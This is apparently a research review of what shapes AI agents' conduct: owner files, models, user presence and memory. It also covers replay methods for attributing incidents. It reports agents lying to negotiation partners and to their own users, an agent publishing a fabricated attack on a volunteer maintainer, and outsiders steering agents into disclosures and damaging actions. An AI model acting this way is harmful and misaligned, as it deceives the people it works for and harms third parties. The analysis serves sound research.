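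The most active agents appear to drift least, but averages over more posts fluctuate less, so these agents would seem more stable even if they changed as much as the others. The comment test also covers an unusual group, since an agent needs 40 posts within 12 days to fill both windows. It would miss a brief effect, because if only the first post after a comment moved closer, by 0.10, the average over 20 posts would rise by just 0.005.

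Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, examined the replies themselves, using 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from the period that Li, Han and colleagues studied. A program labeled each text as negative, neutral or positive, and its labels matched human labels on 84% of 300 test texts. Negative posts received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones.

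| Text being answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

Replies tend to share the tone of the text they answer. When Ben chaabane and colleagues shuffled the labels of the replies, the share of negative replies to negative texts fell from 29.7% to 19.6%, and the share of positive replies rose from 17.0% to 26.7%. They emphasize that most replies to negative texts are neutral, and describe this as neutralization. But neutral replies are common everywhere, and 53.7% of replies to negative texts were still neutral after shuffling, so a negative text does not make a neutral reply more likely.

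Contagion is one possible reason, and subject matter is another, because a post about a data breach and a factual reply to it may both contain negative words. Gloomy agents may also gather in the same communities. Ben chaabane and colleagues acknowledge that reply links show "conversational association, not causal intent". Shuffling replies only within the same community, subject and day would better control for subject and community. Very active agents also contribute a lot to the pattern. Without the most active 10%, the share of negative replies to negative texts fell to 23.5%.

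They found little evidence that moods spread from one day to the next. The average tone of posts correlated with that of comments at 0.550 on the same day and 0.540 on the next. But they tested whether the next-day correlation was higher, and the two could easily be equal if posts affected comments both immediately and a day later.

### Whether the three studies agree

The studies seem to disagree about whether agents influence each other, but they measured different things over different periods.

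| Study | What might have changed | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Han and colleagues | Similarity among long-standing agents in a community | Months | No general increase |
| Li, Li and Zhou | An agent's own posts after it commented on another's | The next 20 posts | No average change |
| Ben chaabane and colleagues | The tone of a reply | A single reply | Similar to the text it answers |

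All three results would follow if the text an agent has just read affects what it writes next but has little lasting effect. A language model produces each reply from the text it is given, so an agent's later posts would change only if it read the same material again or stored something from it. This would also fit the newcomers' first posts. None of the studies tests this explanation directly, and much of the matching in both replies and first posts could come from agents writing about similar subjects.

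The studies also describe the agents' memory differently. Li, Han and colleagues write that Moltbook agents don't appear to have explicit autobiographical memory, while Li, Li and Zhou list agent-level memory as a feature of the platform. OpenClaw agents keep memory files, but the forum data don't show how much each agent uses them.

### What stable behavior implies

Li, Li and Zhou suggest that agents' stability is "an intrinsic property of their underlying model or initial prompt". Wilson and colleagues attribute the behavior of Moltbook agents mainly to the SOUL.md file and less to social feedback. But we can't tell from stability whether the file or the model is responsible, because for most agents neither changes much within two weeks. The same problem applies to the behavior that persisted through Moltbook's instruction changes.

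The lasting differences between agents are somewhat more informative. If most Moltbook agents run on versions of Claude, the model can't explain much of the variety among them, and owners' files and data become more likely causes. But the evidence that most run on Claude comes only from the few agents that named a model.

Chance could also produce lasting differences. Suppose two agents have the same model and the same default files. One happens to write about consciousness on its first day and the other about debugging, and each records this in its log. The next day each agent reads its log and continues with the same subject. After a week the agents have stable and distinct interests that came from neither their owners nor a difference between models. Researchers could measure this effect by starting many identical copies of an agent, letting them keep logs, and checking how much their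 interests diverge.

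## Experiments that vary the model, the instructions or the owner's presence

Experimenters who assign an agent's model or instructions remove the selection effects that complicate field data. Recent experiments of this kind have still produced conflicting results about whether an agent's conduct depends more on its owner or its model.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week, in the closest thing to a controlled experiment on Moltbook itself. Each agent woke about 400 times and followed the same task list: read the feed, comment on posts that interested it, and write a post if it had something to say. The control agent had OpenClaw's default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the other twelve, four had a different personality file, four ran on a different model, and four had extra operating rules.

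| Agent | What differed from the control | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | | 91.9 | 7.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality | 9.3 | 0.0 | 5 |
| Mirror | Personality | 84.3 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Contrarian | Personality | 122.1 | 23.4 | 7 |
| Explainer | Personality | 261.5 | 6.2 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 95.6 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.5 | 2.6 | 6 |
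| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.9 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.9 | 2.1 | 5 |

A passage in the body of the paper concludes that no layer of the configuration dominates in every respect. This fits the results better than the abstract's description of personality as "the dominant behavioral lever", which is based mainly on a 28-fold variation in length across the personality agents.

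Oracle and Explainer had the most extreme lengths, and their files came close to specifying length directly. Oracle's file includes the lines "You speak rarely" and "One precise sentence beats a paragraph", while Explainer's describes an agent that believes in explaining every idea fully. Without these two, the personality agents and the control ranged over only 38 words, from 84.3 to 122.1, compared with a range of 124 words across the models.

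Oracle also asked no questions, because a rule in its file prohibited them. The agent on GPT 5.4 had no such rule but asked none either, probably because of its model. Nobody could tell these two causes apart by counting question marks in the posts.

The control and the personality agents also received a different wake-up message from the agents on other models. Theirs was to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the others' was to engage "with the platform". An ordinary owner's timer doesn't remind the agent of its personality every 20 minutes, so the experiment may overstate how much a personality file affects an agent in everyday use. The Gemini control also can't be compared cleanly with the other four models, because its message was different. Those four can still be compared with each other, and they ranged from 95.6 to 215.9 words.

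Each condition had only one agent, so its hundreds of posts give a good measure of that agent but don't show how much a second agent with the same files would have differed. The control and the four agents with extra rules give a rough idea, because all five had the same model and personality file. Their posts averaged between 66 and 93 words. Mirror's average is within this range, but Oracle's and Explainer's are far outside it, so the files of those two almost certainly changed how much they wrote.

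The same five agents posted in 4 to 11 communities, which covers most of the range in the whole experiment, so the community counts are weak evidence about personality or the model. Wilson and colleagues still attribute the control's eight communities to OpenClaw's default files rather than to the control's model. The files alone can't be the reason, because the agents on other models had the same files and two of them never left the main community.

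The experiment also ran each personality on only one model, so it can't show whether Contrarian would have been more or less argumentative on Claude, or whether a file's effect depends on the model in general. It does show that a personality file can greatly change an agent's behavior when the model is held fixed. But the experimenters wrote these four files to be as different as possible, so the result doesn't show how much real owners' files change behavior.

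### The same person with two models

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), real people supplied the instructions and the experimenters assigned the model. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for an agent, which then traded on the company's Slack without further human involvement. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and their owners exchanged the goods in person.

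Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model. Participants didn't know about this difference.

Random assignment made people with good things to sell no more likely than others to get Opus. Comparing each person's results with the two models also removes any imbalance left by chance. Suppose Dana has a snowboard and many other desirable things, and would make nine deals with Opus and seven with Haiku. Sam has only a bag of ping-pong balls, and would make three deals with Opus and one with Haiku. If Dana gets Opus and Sam gets Haiku, comparing the two people suggests that Opus adds eight deals. Comparing each person's own two markets gives the correct answer of two, because their belongings and instructions are the same in both.

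This comparison uses only the people whose model changed between the two mixed markets, which should be about half of them. They resemble the owners who switch models in field data, but they provide better evidence because a coin flip, rather than the agent's recent conduct, decided the switch, and the second model didn't inherit notes from the first.

By this method, people made 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.001). Anthropic estimated prices by comparing sales of the same item across the four markets.

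| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Instructions to bargain hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | About +$1 after accounting for asking prices (p = 0.275) |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

The median item cost $12, so these differences are substantial. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus handled the sale and $38 when Haiku did.

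The agents also competed with each other, which complicates the result on the number of deals. If a market could support only a fixed number of deals, each Opus agent might have gained one deal at the expense of a Haiku agent. The difference between them would still be two, but giving everyone Opus would not have produced more deals. The price results have a different weakness. As Anthropic acknowledges, the agents decided which sales took place, so the completed sales are not a random sample.

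Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than instructions about bargaining. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the model mattered, because nobody assigned the instructions at random. Claude read the interviews and identified which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, and those participants may have differed from the others in what they owned or how much they wanted to sell it.

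The estimates for instructions are also much less precise, partly because each person gave only one set. The p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly −8 to 18 percentage points for the chance of a sale and −$3.30 to $4.50 for the price a buyer paid. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers as much as Opus did. For the chance of a sale, the table's estimates for the model and the instructions are almost the same size, and neither is significant at the 5% level.

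Adjusting for asking prices removes one way owners influence their agents. Before this adjustment, aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, and they had set asking prices about $26 higher. The adjustment is right if they asked more only because they owned more expensive things, but if they asked more for similar things, their agents earned more because of an instruction, and the adjustment hides that effect. The adjusted result is best read as a finding about bargaining tone with the owner's prices held fixed.

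Agents did follow instructions about style. One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it kept up the persona in listings for a plush dog and throughout a long negotiation over the bike. A study of writing style in this market would have found a very strong owner influence, although a study of prices found none.

Some of what the agents wrote came from neither the owner nor the task. One apologized for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place, where it had "a whole conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic describes such details as confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. On Moltbook, readers could mistake a sentence like this for a private fact about the owner.

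Participants were poor judges of how much their model contributed. Of the 28 who had each model once and ranked the results, 17 preferred those from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Their average fairness ratings for the two models' deals were 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

### Many people instructing one model

*Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, found much stronger effects of instructions in negotiations over a used car. Participants wrote one strategy for an agent that would buy a 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent that would sell it. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so any deal divided $4,000 between them. Without a deal, neither gained anything. Participants earned a bonus based on their agents' gains and could test their instructions as often as they liked.

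Everybody therefore had the same goal, facts and incentive, so differences in taste or in what people owned could not affect the results, unlike in Project Deal. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) nonetheless reports that outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people who negotiated for themselves, and that the outcomes varied with who had written the instructions.

*Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives more detailed figures, but it is a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers and has an interest in the result. In the experiment, 299 people wrote instructions for agents and 304 negotiated in person. Each buyer agent met many seller agents, so the experimenters could separate a writer's usual result from the luck of meeting a particular opponent. Differences between writers accounted for about 73% of the variation in how agents divided the $4,000.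 People split the money evenly in about 35% of their deals with each other, compared with 14% of deals between agents.

eLLMo concludes that who writes the instructions matters more than which model runs them. The 73% can't support this, because every agent in that comparison ran on the same model. In slides on the study, Imas does report that better models made "not much of a difference", but gives no figure.

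The study is useful for comparing owners and agents because it measured the writers as well as their instructions. The writers' demographic and personality measures explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes. A numerical representation of the instructions explained 63%, though a representation with many numbers can fit some noise. If the 17% and the 73% refer to the same variation, the measured traits accounted for about a quarter of the writers' influence. Imas and colleagues attribute much of the rest to "machine fluency", a person's skill at getting an agent to pursue their goals.

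A researcher who looked only for links between owners' traits and agents' results would therefore have missed most of the owners' influence. An agent can depend heavily on its owner's instructions without resembling its owner in anything the researcher has measured. This could also explain the weak correlations that Luo and colleagues found between tweets and agent posts.

An owner's influence can even produce the opposite of resemblance between owner and agent. *Agentic Interactions* reports that some associations with gender and personality reversed when agents negotiated. According to eLLMo, women did worse than men when selling in person, but agents with instructions written by women did better as sellers than those with instructions written by men. Someone testing for resemblance could have taken this reversal as evidence against influence.

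Anthropic notes that its own result on instructions is in tension with the car study, but the two measured different things. Project Deal tested only whether the instructions asked for aggressive bargaining, while the 73% covers everything a person wrote. Anthropic also prepared its agents' instructions from interviews conducted by Claude, which may have evened out differences in how well people can instruct an agent. In the car study, people wrote and tested a full strategy themselves.

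Aggression may not be much of an advantage. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, according to MIT Sloan, though many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win. Here too, nobody assigned the instructions at random, and people who wrote ruthless ones may have made other mistakes. But if aggression brings little benefit on average, an experiment could find that asking for it has no effect, even where instructions matter a great deal overall.

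### The effect of a user who is merely present

Owners also affect their agents by being available while the agents work. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, such as agreeing on a price for a bicycle or dividing camping supplies. Both sides in each negotiation ran on the same model.

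In half of the negotiations, neither agent had a user, and each received a written description of its side's preferences. In the other half, one agent had a user with the same preferences. The agent could consult this user privately and needed their approval to close a deal. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

Pan and colleagues also tried two less active users. One took part in an opening discussion and then left everything to the agent. The other gave only neutral replies throughout, such as "I'll leave it to you".

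| User | Change in payout | Negotiations with misconduct toward the other side | Negotiations with misconduct toward the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.6% | Not possible |
| Passive | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Opening discussion only | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

The payouts depended on what the user said, since a passive user produced no gain and an opening discussion produced about half the gain. The gain also varied by game, averaging 36% in one where players agreed on a single price, but it was indistinguishable from zero in two where they divided several kinds of goods.

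Misconduct followed a different pattern. It included false statements about the negotiation, invented urgency, and offers of things outside the game. An active user raised the rate of misconduct toward the other side by 2.9 points, and a passive user raised it by 1.1, nearly 40% as much. For misconduct toward the user, the passive rate was 60% of the active one. A user who says "I'll leave it to you" hasn't asked the agent to misstate an offer, so the content of the misconduct can't have come from the user.

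Under the definitions used here, the rise still counts as owner influence, because the owner's involvement is part of the set-up and the model stayed the same. It also shows a strong interaction, because the user's effect depended on the model. With an active user, the rate of misconduct toward the other side rose from 3.4% to 12.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, an increase of 9.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it fell from 1.4% to 0.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 10.5 points, so it makes little sense to attribute the 9.5-point rise to the user alone.

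Agents sometimes went against what the user had just told them. One user explained that a target was important but flexible, and warned the agent not to make up a tougher limit. The agent then told the other side that the target was non-negotiable. Agents presented flexible preferences as fixed in 17.4% of negotiations with an active user and 2.9% of those without one. Pan and colleagues counted this as a bargaining tactic, not as misconduct.

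Much of what they did count may not have been dishonest. The most common misconduct toward the other side was a false statement about the state of the negotiation, and one of their examples is an agent that said an offer had risen by $1,000 when it had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. This could be an error. Misconduct also had essentially no correlation with payouts, which fits confusion better than strategy.

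Negotiations with a user went on longer, which gives more opportunities for errors. Controlling for the number of turns reduced the increase in misconduct toward the other side from 2.9 to 2.0 points, so length explains about a third of the increase. A language model judged which statements were misconduct, and Pan and colleagues checked its judgments against one author's labels for 20 negotiations, a small sample for behavior this rare.

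Adding a user also changes the procedure, since the agent gains a second conversation and a duty to report. In extra runs on four models, Pan and colleagues removed the approval step, and misconduct toward the user fell from 13.4% to 4.3%. Much of that misconduct had evidently occurred when the agent described the proposed deal. They also gave the agent the user's preferences directly, as in the condition without a user. Misconduct toward the other side was still 7.8%, compared with 1.1% without a user, so having to ask for the preferences did not cause the difference.

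Simulated users may not behave like real owners, and the experiment covered only negotiation. Still, the result suggests that when an agent misbehaves while in close contact with its owner, the contact may have contributed, even if the owner never asked for the misbehavior and would have objected to it. The result also points to a limit of the full swap, since copying files doesn't give the agent anyone to consult.

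### Stored information about the owner

A personal agent usually works from notes about its owner rather than from a live conversation, and which notes it sees depends on what it is doing. Under the default rules that Wilson and colleagues reproduce, OpenClaw agents should read the owner's profile and the last two days' notes at the start of every session, but open the long-term memory file only in direct chats with the owner, to keep personal details from reaching strangers. An agent that follows these rules may therefore use the long-term notes when answering its owner but not when posting in public.

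The agents with extra rules provide a small test of memory. Two of them had wide freedom to act and two had orders to be cautious. In each pair, one kept its notes between sessions and one had them wiped.

| | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with memory | 89.0 | 18.6 | 8 |
| Free, without memory | 66.2 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Cautious, with memory | 84.5 | 5.0 | 4 |
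| Cautious, without memory | 93.2 | 5.3 | 11 |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the cautious agent without memory visited so many communities because it couldn't form habits. But the free agent without memory visited fewer than its counterpart with memory. Memory might have opposite effects under different rules, or these might be chance differences between single agents. OpenClaw also kept one session running across wake-ups, so the agents without notes may still have seen some of their earlier activity. The notes recorded a week on Moltbook rather than years of somebody's life, so the experiment tests memory in general more than information about an owner.

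Other experiments have given models information about a user. Pan and colleagues cite work by Shomik Jain and others, presented in 2026, in which models agreed with users more when the context included their interaction history. Dabas and colleagues found that notes on a user's traits, such as impatience, made models choose worse settings in tasks where those traits were irrelevant.

A study of stored context has to separate two effects. Having any user's history in context may make a model more agreeable, which would change all agents in a similar way, whoever owns them. The details of a particular owner's history may have a further effect, and only that effect could make an agent resemble its owner.

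Testing each agent with no notes, with a stranger's notes and with its owner's notes would separate the effect of having any notes from the effect of the owner's in particular. Suppose an agent endorses a mistaken claim 30% of the time without notes, 42% with a stranger's and 45% with its owner's. Having notes at all would then account for 12 points, and having the owner's notes for only 3 more. Comparing only the owner's notes with no notes would show a 15-point effect, most of which a stranger's notes would also have produced. The test would have to use the same model throughout and notes of similar length.

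### Why the experiments rank the causes differently

The experiments varied the owner's side and the model by different amounts and looked at different outcomes.

| Experiment | Variation on the owner's side | Variation in models | Outcome | Larger difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Four contrasting personality files and the default | Five models | Length of posts | Owner's side |
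| Anthropic | Whether the owner asked for hard bargaining | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 | Prices | Model |
| Imas and colleagues | Strategies by hundreds of people | One model in the main comparison | Division of $4,000 | Owner's side |
| Pan and colleagues | Active user or none | Eight models | Misconduct toward the other side | Model: 12.5 points between models with a user present, 2.9 on average between a user and none |

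A different range of conditions can change which factor ranks first. In the Moltbook experiment, the variance in average length was 2.8 times as large across the personality agents and the control as across the five models. Variance scales with the square of distance, so if each personality file had moved length only half as far from the control, the variance across personalities would have been a quarter as large. The model would then have ranked first, even though the models behaved exactly as before.

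In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 games in which one agent asked for money and another had $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible. Fifteen models played both roles. The choice of model holding the money explained 47% of the variance in how much was given away, compared with 2% for the choice of model asking.

Three of the fifteen models almost never gave anything away. Sadab and colleagues had trained two others on persuasive conversations, and one of these gave away 84% of the money, up from 12% before that training. Without these five models, the shares were 22% and 4%, so the holder still mattered more, but by a factor of about 5 instead of 25.

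The 47% and the 2% both come from the same fifteen models, so the share of an agent's conduct that its model explains depends on the agent's role, even within one game. The holder's instructions never varied, so they explain none of the variance, but an owner who told the agent to be generous would surely have changed the result.

The choice of outcome can matter as much as the range. Sadab and colleagues also varied whether the agent asking for money was instructed to speak for one identifiable person or for a group in a crisis. An individual was named in 80% of the messages under the first instruction and 44% under the second. The holders gave 19.8% of their money under the first and 22.0% under the second, and the experiment could rule out all but a small difference. As with Rowan's cowboy, the instructions strongly affected the wording but had no detectable effect on the money.

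Different conduct can also produce similar results. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading game in which groups of people achieved 59% of the possible gains and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. People proposed fairer trades, which others often rejected, while the agents made cautious offers that usually succeeded. Someone who compared only the gains would miss this difference.

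Even the choice between simulated and real people can change which factor has the strongest effect. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulations with an experiment on 290 people. The candidate's personality had the strongest effects in simulated job negotiations, but the AI's characteristics, especially its transparency, had the strongest effects when the candidates were real. One possible reason is that a model instructed to act extraverted does so more consistently than a person who scores high on extraversion. If so, experiments that give agents invented personalities, like the one on Moltbook, will tend to exaggerate the owner's influence.

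To estimate the share for personal agents in general, researchers would need to sample the files and models that people actually use, in proportion to their use. Participants in Project Deal and the car study wrote or dictated real instructions, but for a single task that the experimenters had set. Their instructions lack the months of notes and corrections that an owner's files contain.

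## Single incidents and what owners say about their agents

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's owner later came forward, described how they had run it, and released its personality file. Few incidents have left so much evidence, but it still isn't enough to tell how far the owner or the model caused the attack.

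### The attack and the owner's account

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) explains that rejecting a change proposed by Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, was routine because the project accepts new code only when a human who understands it is involved. Rathbun responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post drew on Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information from the web, included invented details, and argued that he had acted out of prejudice and insecurity. A second post listed lessons such as "Research is weaponizable". The agent later published an apology.

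The owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published their statement. They called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, create its own scheduled tasks and blog often. Most of their messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent told them about the negative reaction, they wrote only "you should act more professional".

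The owner probably left out a "not" in the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, the line is a confession, but it stands between two denials in the statement.

Even if the whole account is true, the owner influenced what happened. The OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely acted on their own and usually asked for detailed instructions. Rathbun also reported to its owner, who told it not to ask. That instruction removed a chance for a person to stop the post. An agent can be under strong owner influence even when it acts without an order.

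### Who wrote the personality file

Rathbun's SOUL.md begins "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Shambaugh notes that the corresponding line in OpenClaw's default file is "You're becoming someone". The default's "Have opinions" became "Have strong opinions". Rathbun's file also includes "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech" and a rule that begins "Don't be an asshole" and ends "Everything else is fair game". The file contains no instruction to attack or retaliate against anyone.

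The owner and the agent could both edit this file. Misspellings suggest that a person wrote some lines, while others resemble a model's writing. The owner did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or took their present form, but said that the agent had spent time on the forum Moltbook early on. A line could therefore have come from the owner, the model, or something the model read there. The file also includes an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any change, so the owner may once have had a record of the edits.

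Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the owner came forward, but the owner released only one version. If the agent edited the file after the attack, that version may differ from the one the model read when it wrote the post. A matching version without the last few lines appeared on the agent's blog, but this is weak confirmation because the owner could also post there.

### Shambaugh's odds

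Shambaugh weighed three explanations, and divided the most likely one according to who had written the personality file.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Main source of the hostility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without an order, and the owner had written a combative file | 75% for this and the next row together | The owner's file |
| The agent acted without an order, and had largely written the file itself | | The model, the default file and what the agent had read |
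| The owner ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The owner's instruction or the model's draft |
| A person wrote the attack or prompted it in an ordinary chat | 5% | That person |

The 75% is the chance that nobody ordered the attack, not the chance that the model's disposition caused it. Shambaugh thought the truth probably lay between the first two rows. If we split the 75% evenly between them and assume an owner who approved the attack also asked for it, the chance that the hostility came mainly from a person's words would be 62.5%.

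Much of the evidence supports only part of the conclusion. The posts had many marks of AI writing, and the agent produced two posts of about 1,000 words each faster than a person could have done the research. A person is therefore unlikely to have written them by hand, but the agent would have produced the same text at the same speed if it had been told to write them.

The agent's activity is similarly limited as evidence. Shambaugh used GitHub records to show that Rathbun had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was operating autonomously, but acknowledged that it didn't show whether the owner had directed the attack, which would have taken only one message. The times of day didn't help either, because the agent was often replying to people, so its activity followed theirs.

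What happened afterward is better evidence that the owner didn't order the attack. The agent apologized and attacked nobody else, which would be surprising if the owner had wanted to provoke people. The attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that the owner wasn't paying close attention. But the owner was anonymous, waited six days, had an obvious reason to minimize their part, and could have invented the personality file.

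To support the possibility that no agent was involved, Shambaugh cites an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. This appears to be Li's figure for agents with irregular posting times, which does not show that people wrote their posts. The AI Incident Database has kept the uncertainty in its title for the incident, in which Rathbun "Allegedly Published" the post (*Report 6894*, 2026).

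### Two questions about one act

Attributing the attack requires knowing who typed what, whether the attack would have happened with another model and the same files, and whether it would have happened with the same model and OpenClaw's default files. It may have happened only because of the combination of this model and these files.

Suppose a researcher could return the agent to the moment after Shambaugh rejected its code and let it continue 1,000 times under each of four conditions. These invented results count the runs that end in a personal attack:

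| | Rathbun's files | Default files |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the post | 50 | 5 |
| Another model | 5 | 1 |

With the original model and files, 50 runs end in an attack. With the default files, only 5 do, so at most 5 of the 50 attacks would have happened without Rathbun's files, and at least 90% depended on them. By the same reasoning, at least 90% depended on the model. These figures add up to more than 100% because most of the attacks depended on both, and as in the bargaining example, no single share can be assigned to the owner.

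*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows the same problem with two steps in an agent's work. In a simulated process, the outcome was bad only if both steps went wrong. Changing one step at a time made each look almost fully responsible, so their effects added up to more than the total. The Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps can be changed, gave them 0.44 and 0.45 out of a total effect of about 0.91. Such a division can help a developer decide what to examine first, but repairing either step alone would still prevent most of the failures.

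The invented table also shows why one replay is not enough. Even with nothing changed, 950 of the 1,000 runs contain no attack, so a researcher who switched to the default files, ran the agent once and saw no attack would learn almost nothing about the files.

The answers also depend on how the model or the files are changed. Rathbun's owner switched between several models from several companies, and their published account doesn't identify which one wrote the post. Until somebody finds out, "another model" has no definite meaning. A researcher could replace the whole SOUL.md with the default, which would test the owner's and agent's combined edits, or delete only "Don't stand down", which would test that one sentence.

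### How a replay works

Shah's method begins with a record of everything the model received before a decision: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The researcher restores that state, changes one thing and runs the agent from there many times. The researcher can, for example, replace a tool's result, edit the context or switch the model from that point on. For Rathbun, the researcher could replace SOUL.md as an edit to the context, though the agent's logs and earlier messages might still reflect the old file.

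A researcher can also resample one of the agent's decisions, changing nothing else, to find the step at which the outcome became likely. A harmful outcome often becomes likely before the step that carries it out. For example, the attack on Shambaugh may already have been likely when Rathbun began searching his history, before it ran the command to upload the post.

Redrawing an early decision also redraws every later one, so an irrelevant first step can seem important when the real cause came later. Shah's solution is to look for the latest step at which a new draw still clearly changes the outcome.

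Canale and Soulis (2026) add a placebo in *ReplayRCA*. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock. After an agent failed a task, the program restored the exact state before a chosen step and checked that every earlier result matched. It then substituted a new action and let the same agent continue from there five times. In the placebo runs, the program restored the same state but repeated the agent's original action. The difference in success rates measures the effect of the substitution, because both sets include successes that a second try alone would have produced.

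Canale and Soulis found that repeating a run can change its outcome. They began with 78 failures on tasks where the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts. When they replayed these runs from an early step with the original action, 16 of the 78 succeeded at least twice in five tries, so they excluded those 16 as too unstable. An attack that occurs in 5% of replays would be much harder to study. Five replays would contain no attack 77% of the time, and even with 1,000 replays, the 95% interval for the attack rate would run from about 3.8% to 6.5%.

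A replay can find that a step had no effect on the outcome even though the step influenced what happened in the run. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an example with two steps. The first retrieves a 0 or a 1. The second usually copies that number but reverses it one time in ten, and the outcome is the average of the two numbers. If the first step retrieves a 1 and the second reverses it to 0, the average is one half. If a researcher replays that run with the same chance events but changes the first number to 0, the second becomes 1 and the average is still one half. The first step seems to have no effect, although changing it changed both numbers.

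Mahale also describes a simpler failure. If a model always takes the same action in a given state, redrawing that action can't change the outcome, however decisive the action was. A researcher would then have to change the files or the model to learn anything.

### What a replay of the Rathbun case would need

Nobody appears to have published a replay of the Rathbun incident. The closest academic work, *No One to Blame* (2026), applies 20 diagnostic questions about accountability to OpenClaw, using Shambaugh's report, OpenClaw's documentation and a security analysis. It does not rerun the agent.

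A faithful replay would need the following:

- every file the model received, as it stood before the attack, including the memory and daily logs
- the session's messages, including the owner's short replies
- the model's exact version and settings, and the version of OpenClaw
- copies of the GitHub discussion and web pages that the agent read
- substitutes for its tools, so that a replay doesn't publish another attack

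The public has the agent's GitHub activity, its blog and one version of SOUL.md. The owner may have some of the rest, but the model's developer may have withdrawn or changed the model since February. Shah notes that a hosted service can give different answers even with the same model and a setting meant to remove randomness, because of how it groups requests. Shah reproduced runs exactly with a model on a local machine. Shah's demonstrations used substitutes for real tools, so the method has not been tested on anything like the open web.

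Researchers could still run a weaker experiment today by giving several current models either Rathbun's published file or the default file, simulating a code rejection, and counting the attacks. This would show whether a file like Rathbun's makes attacks more common and whether the effect depends on the model. The results could be used to estimate the risk from similar agents, but they couldn't establish what caused the post about Shambaugh.

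The European Union's AI Act will require records for high-risk systems, which would probably not include a hobbyist's coding agent. The Act has given people a right to an explanation of certain decisions since 2 August 2026. But as Mahale points out, the EU has postponed the record-keeping duties, which could support such explanations, until 2 December 2027.

### Steering by people other than the owner

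Both questions about the Rathbun case involve varying the owner's files or the model, but other people also write to agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six OpenClaw agents, most of which belonged to somebody else. People with no authority over an agent got it to follow their requests, disclose information and take damaging actions. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. The experimenters deliberately gave outsiders access that OpenClaw's security advice warns against, so the cases show that outsiders can steer agents but not how often this happens.

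Because agents can edit their own files, an agent might also save a stranger's suggestion to one of them. The suggestion could then affect the agent weeks later, when it would look like something the owner had written. Rathbun could have saved such suggestions during its time on Moltbook.

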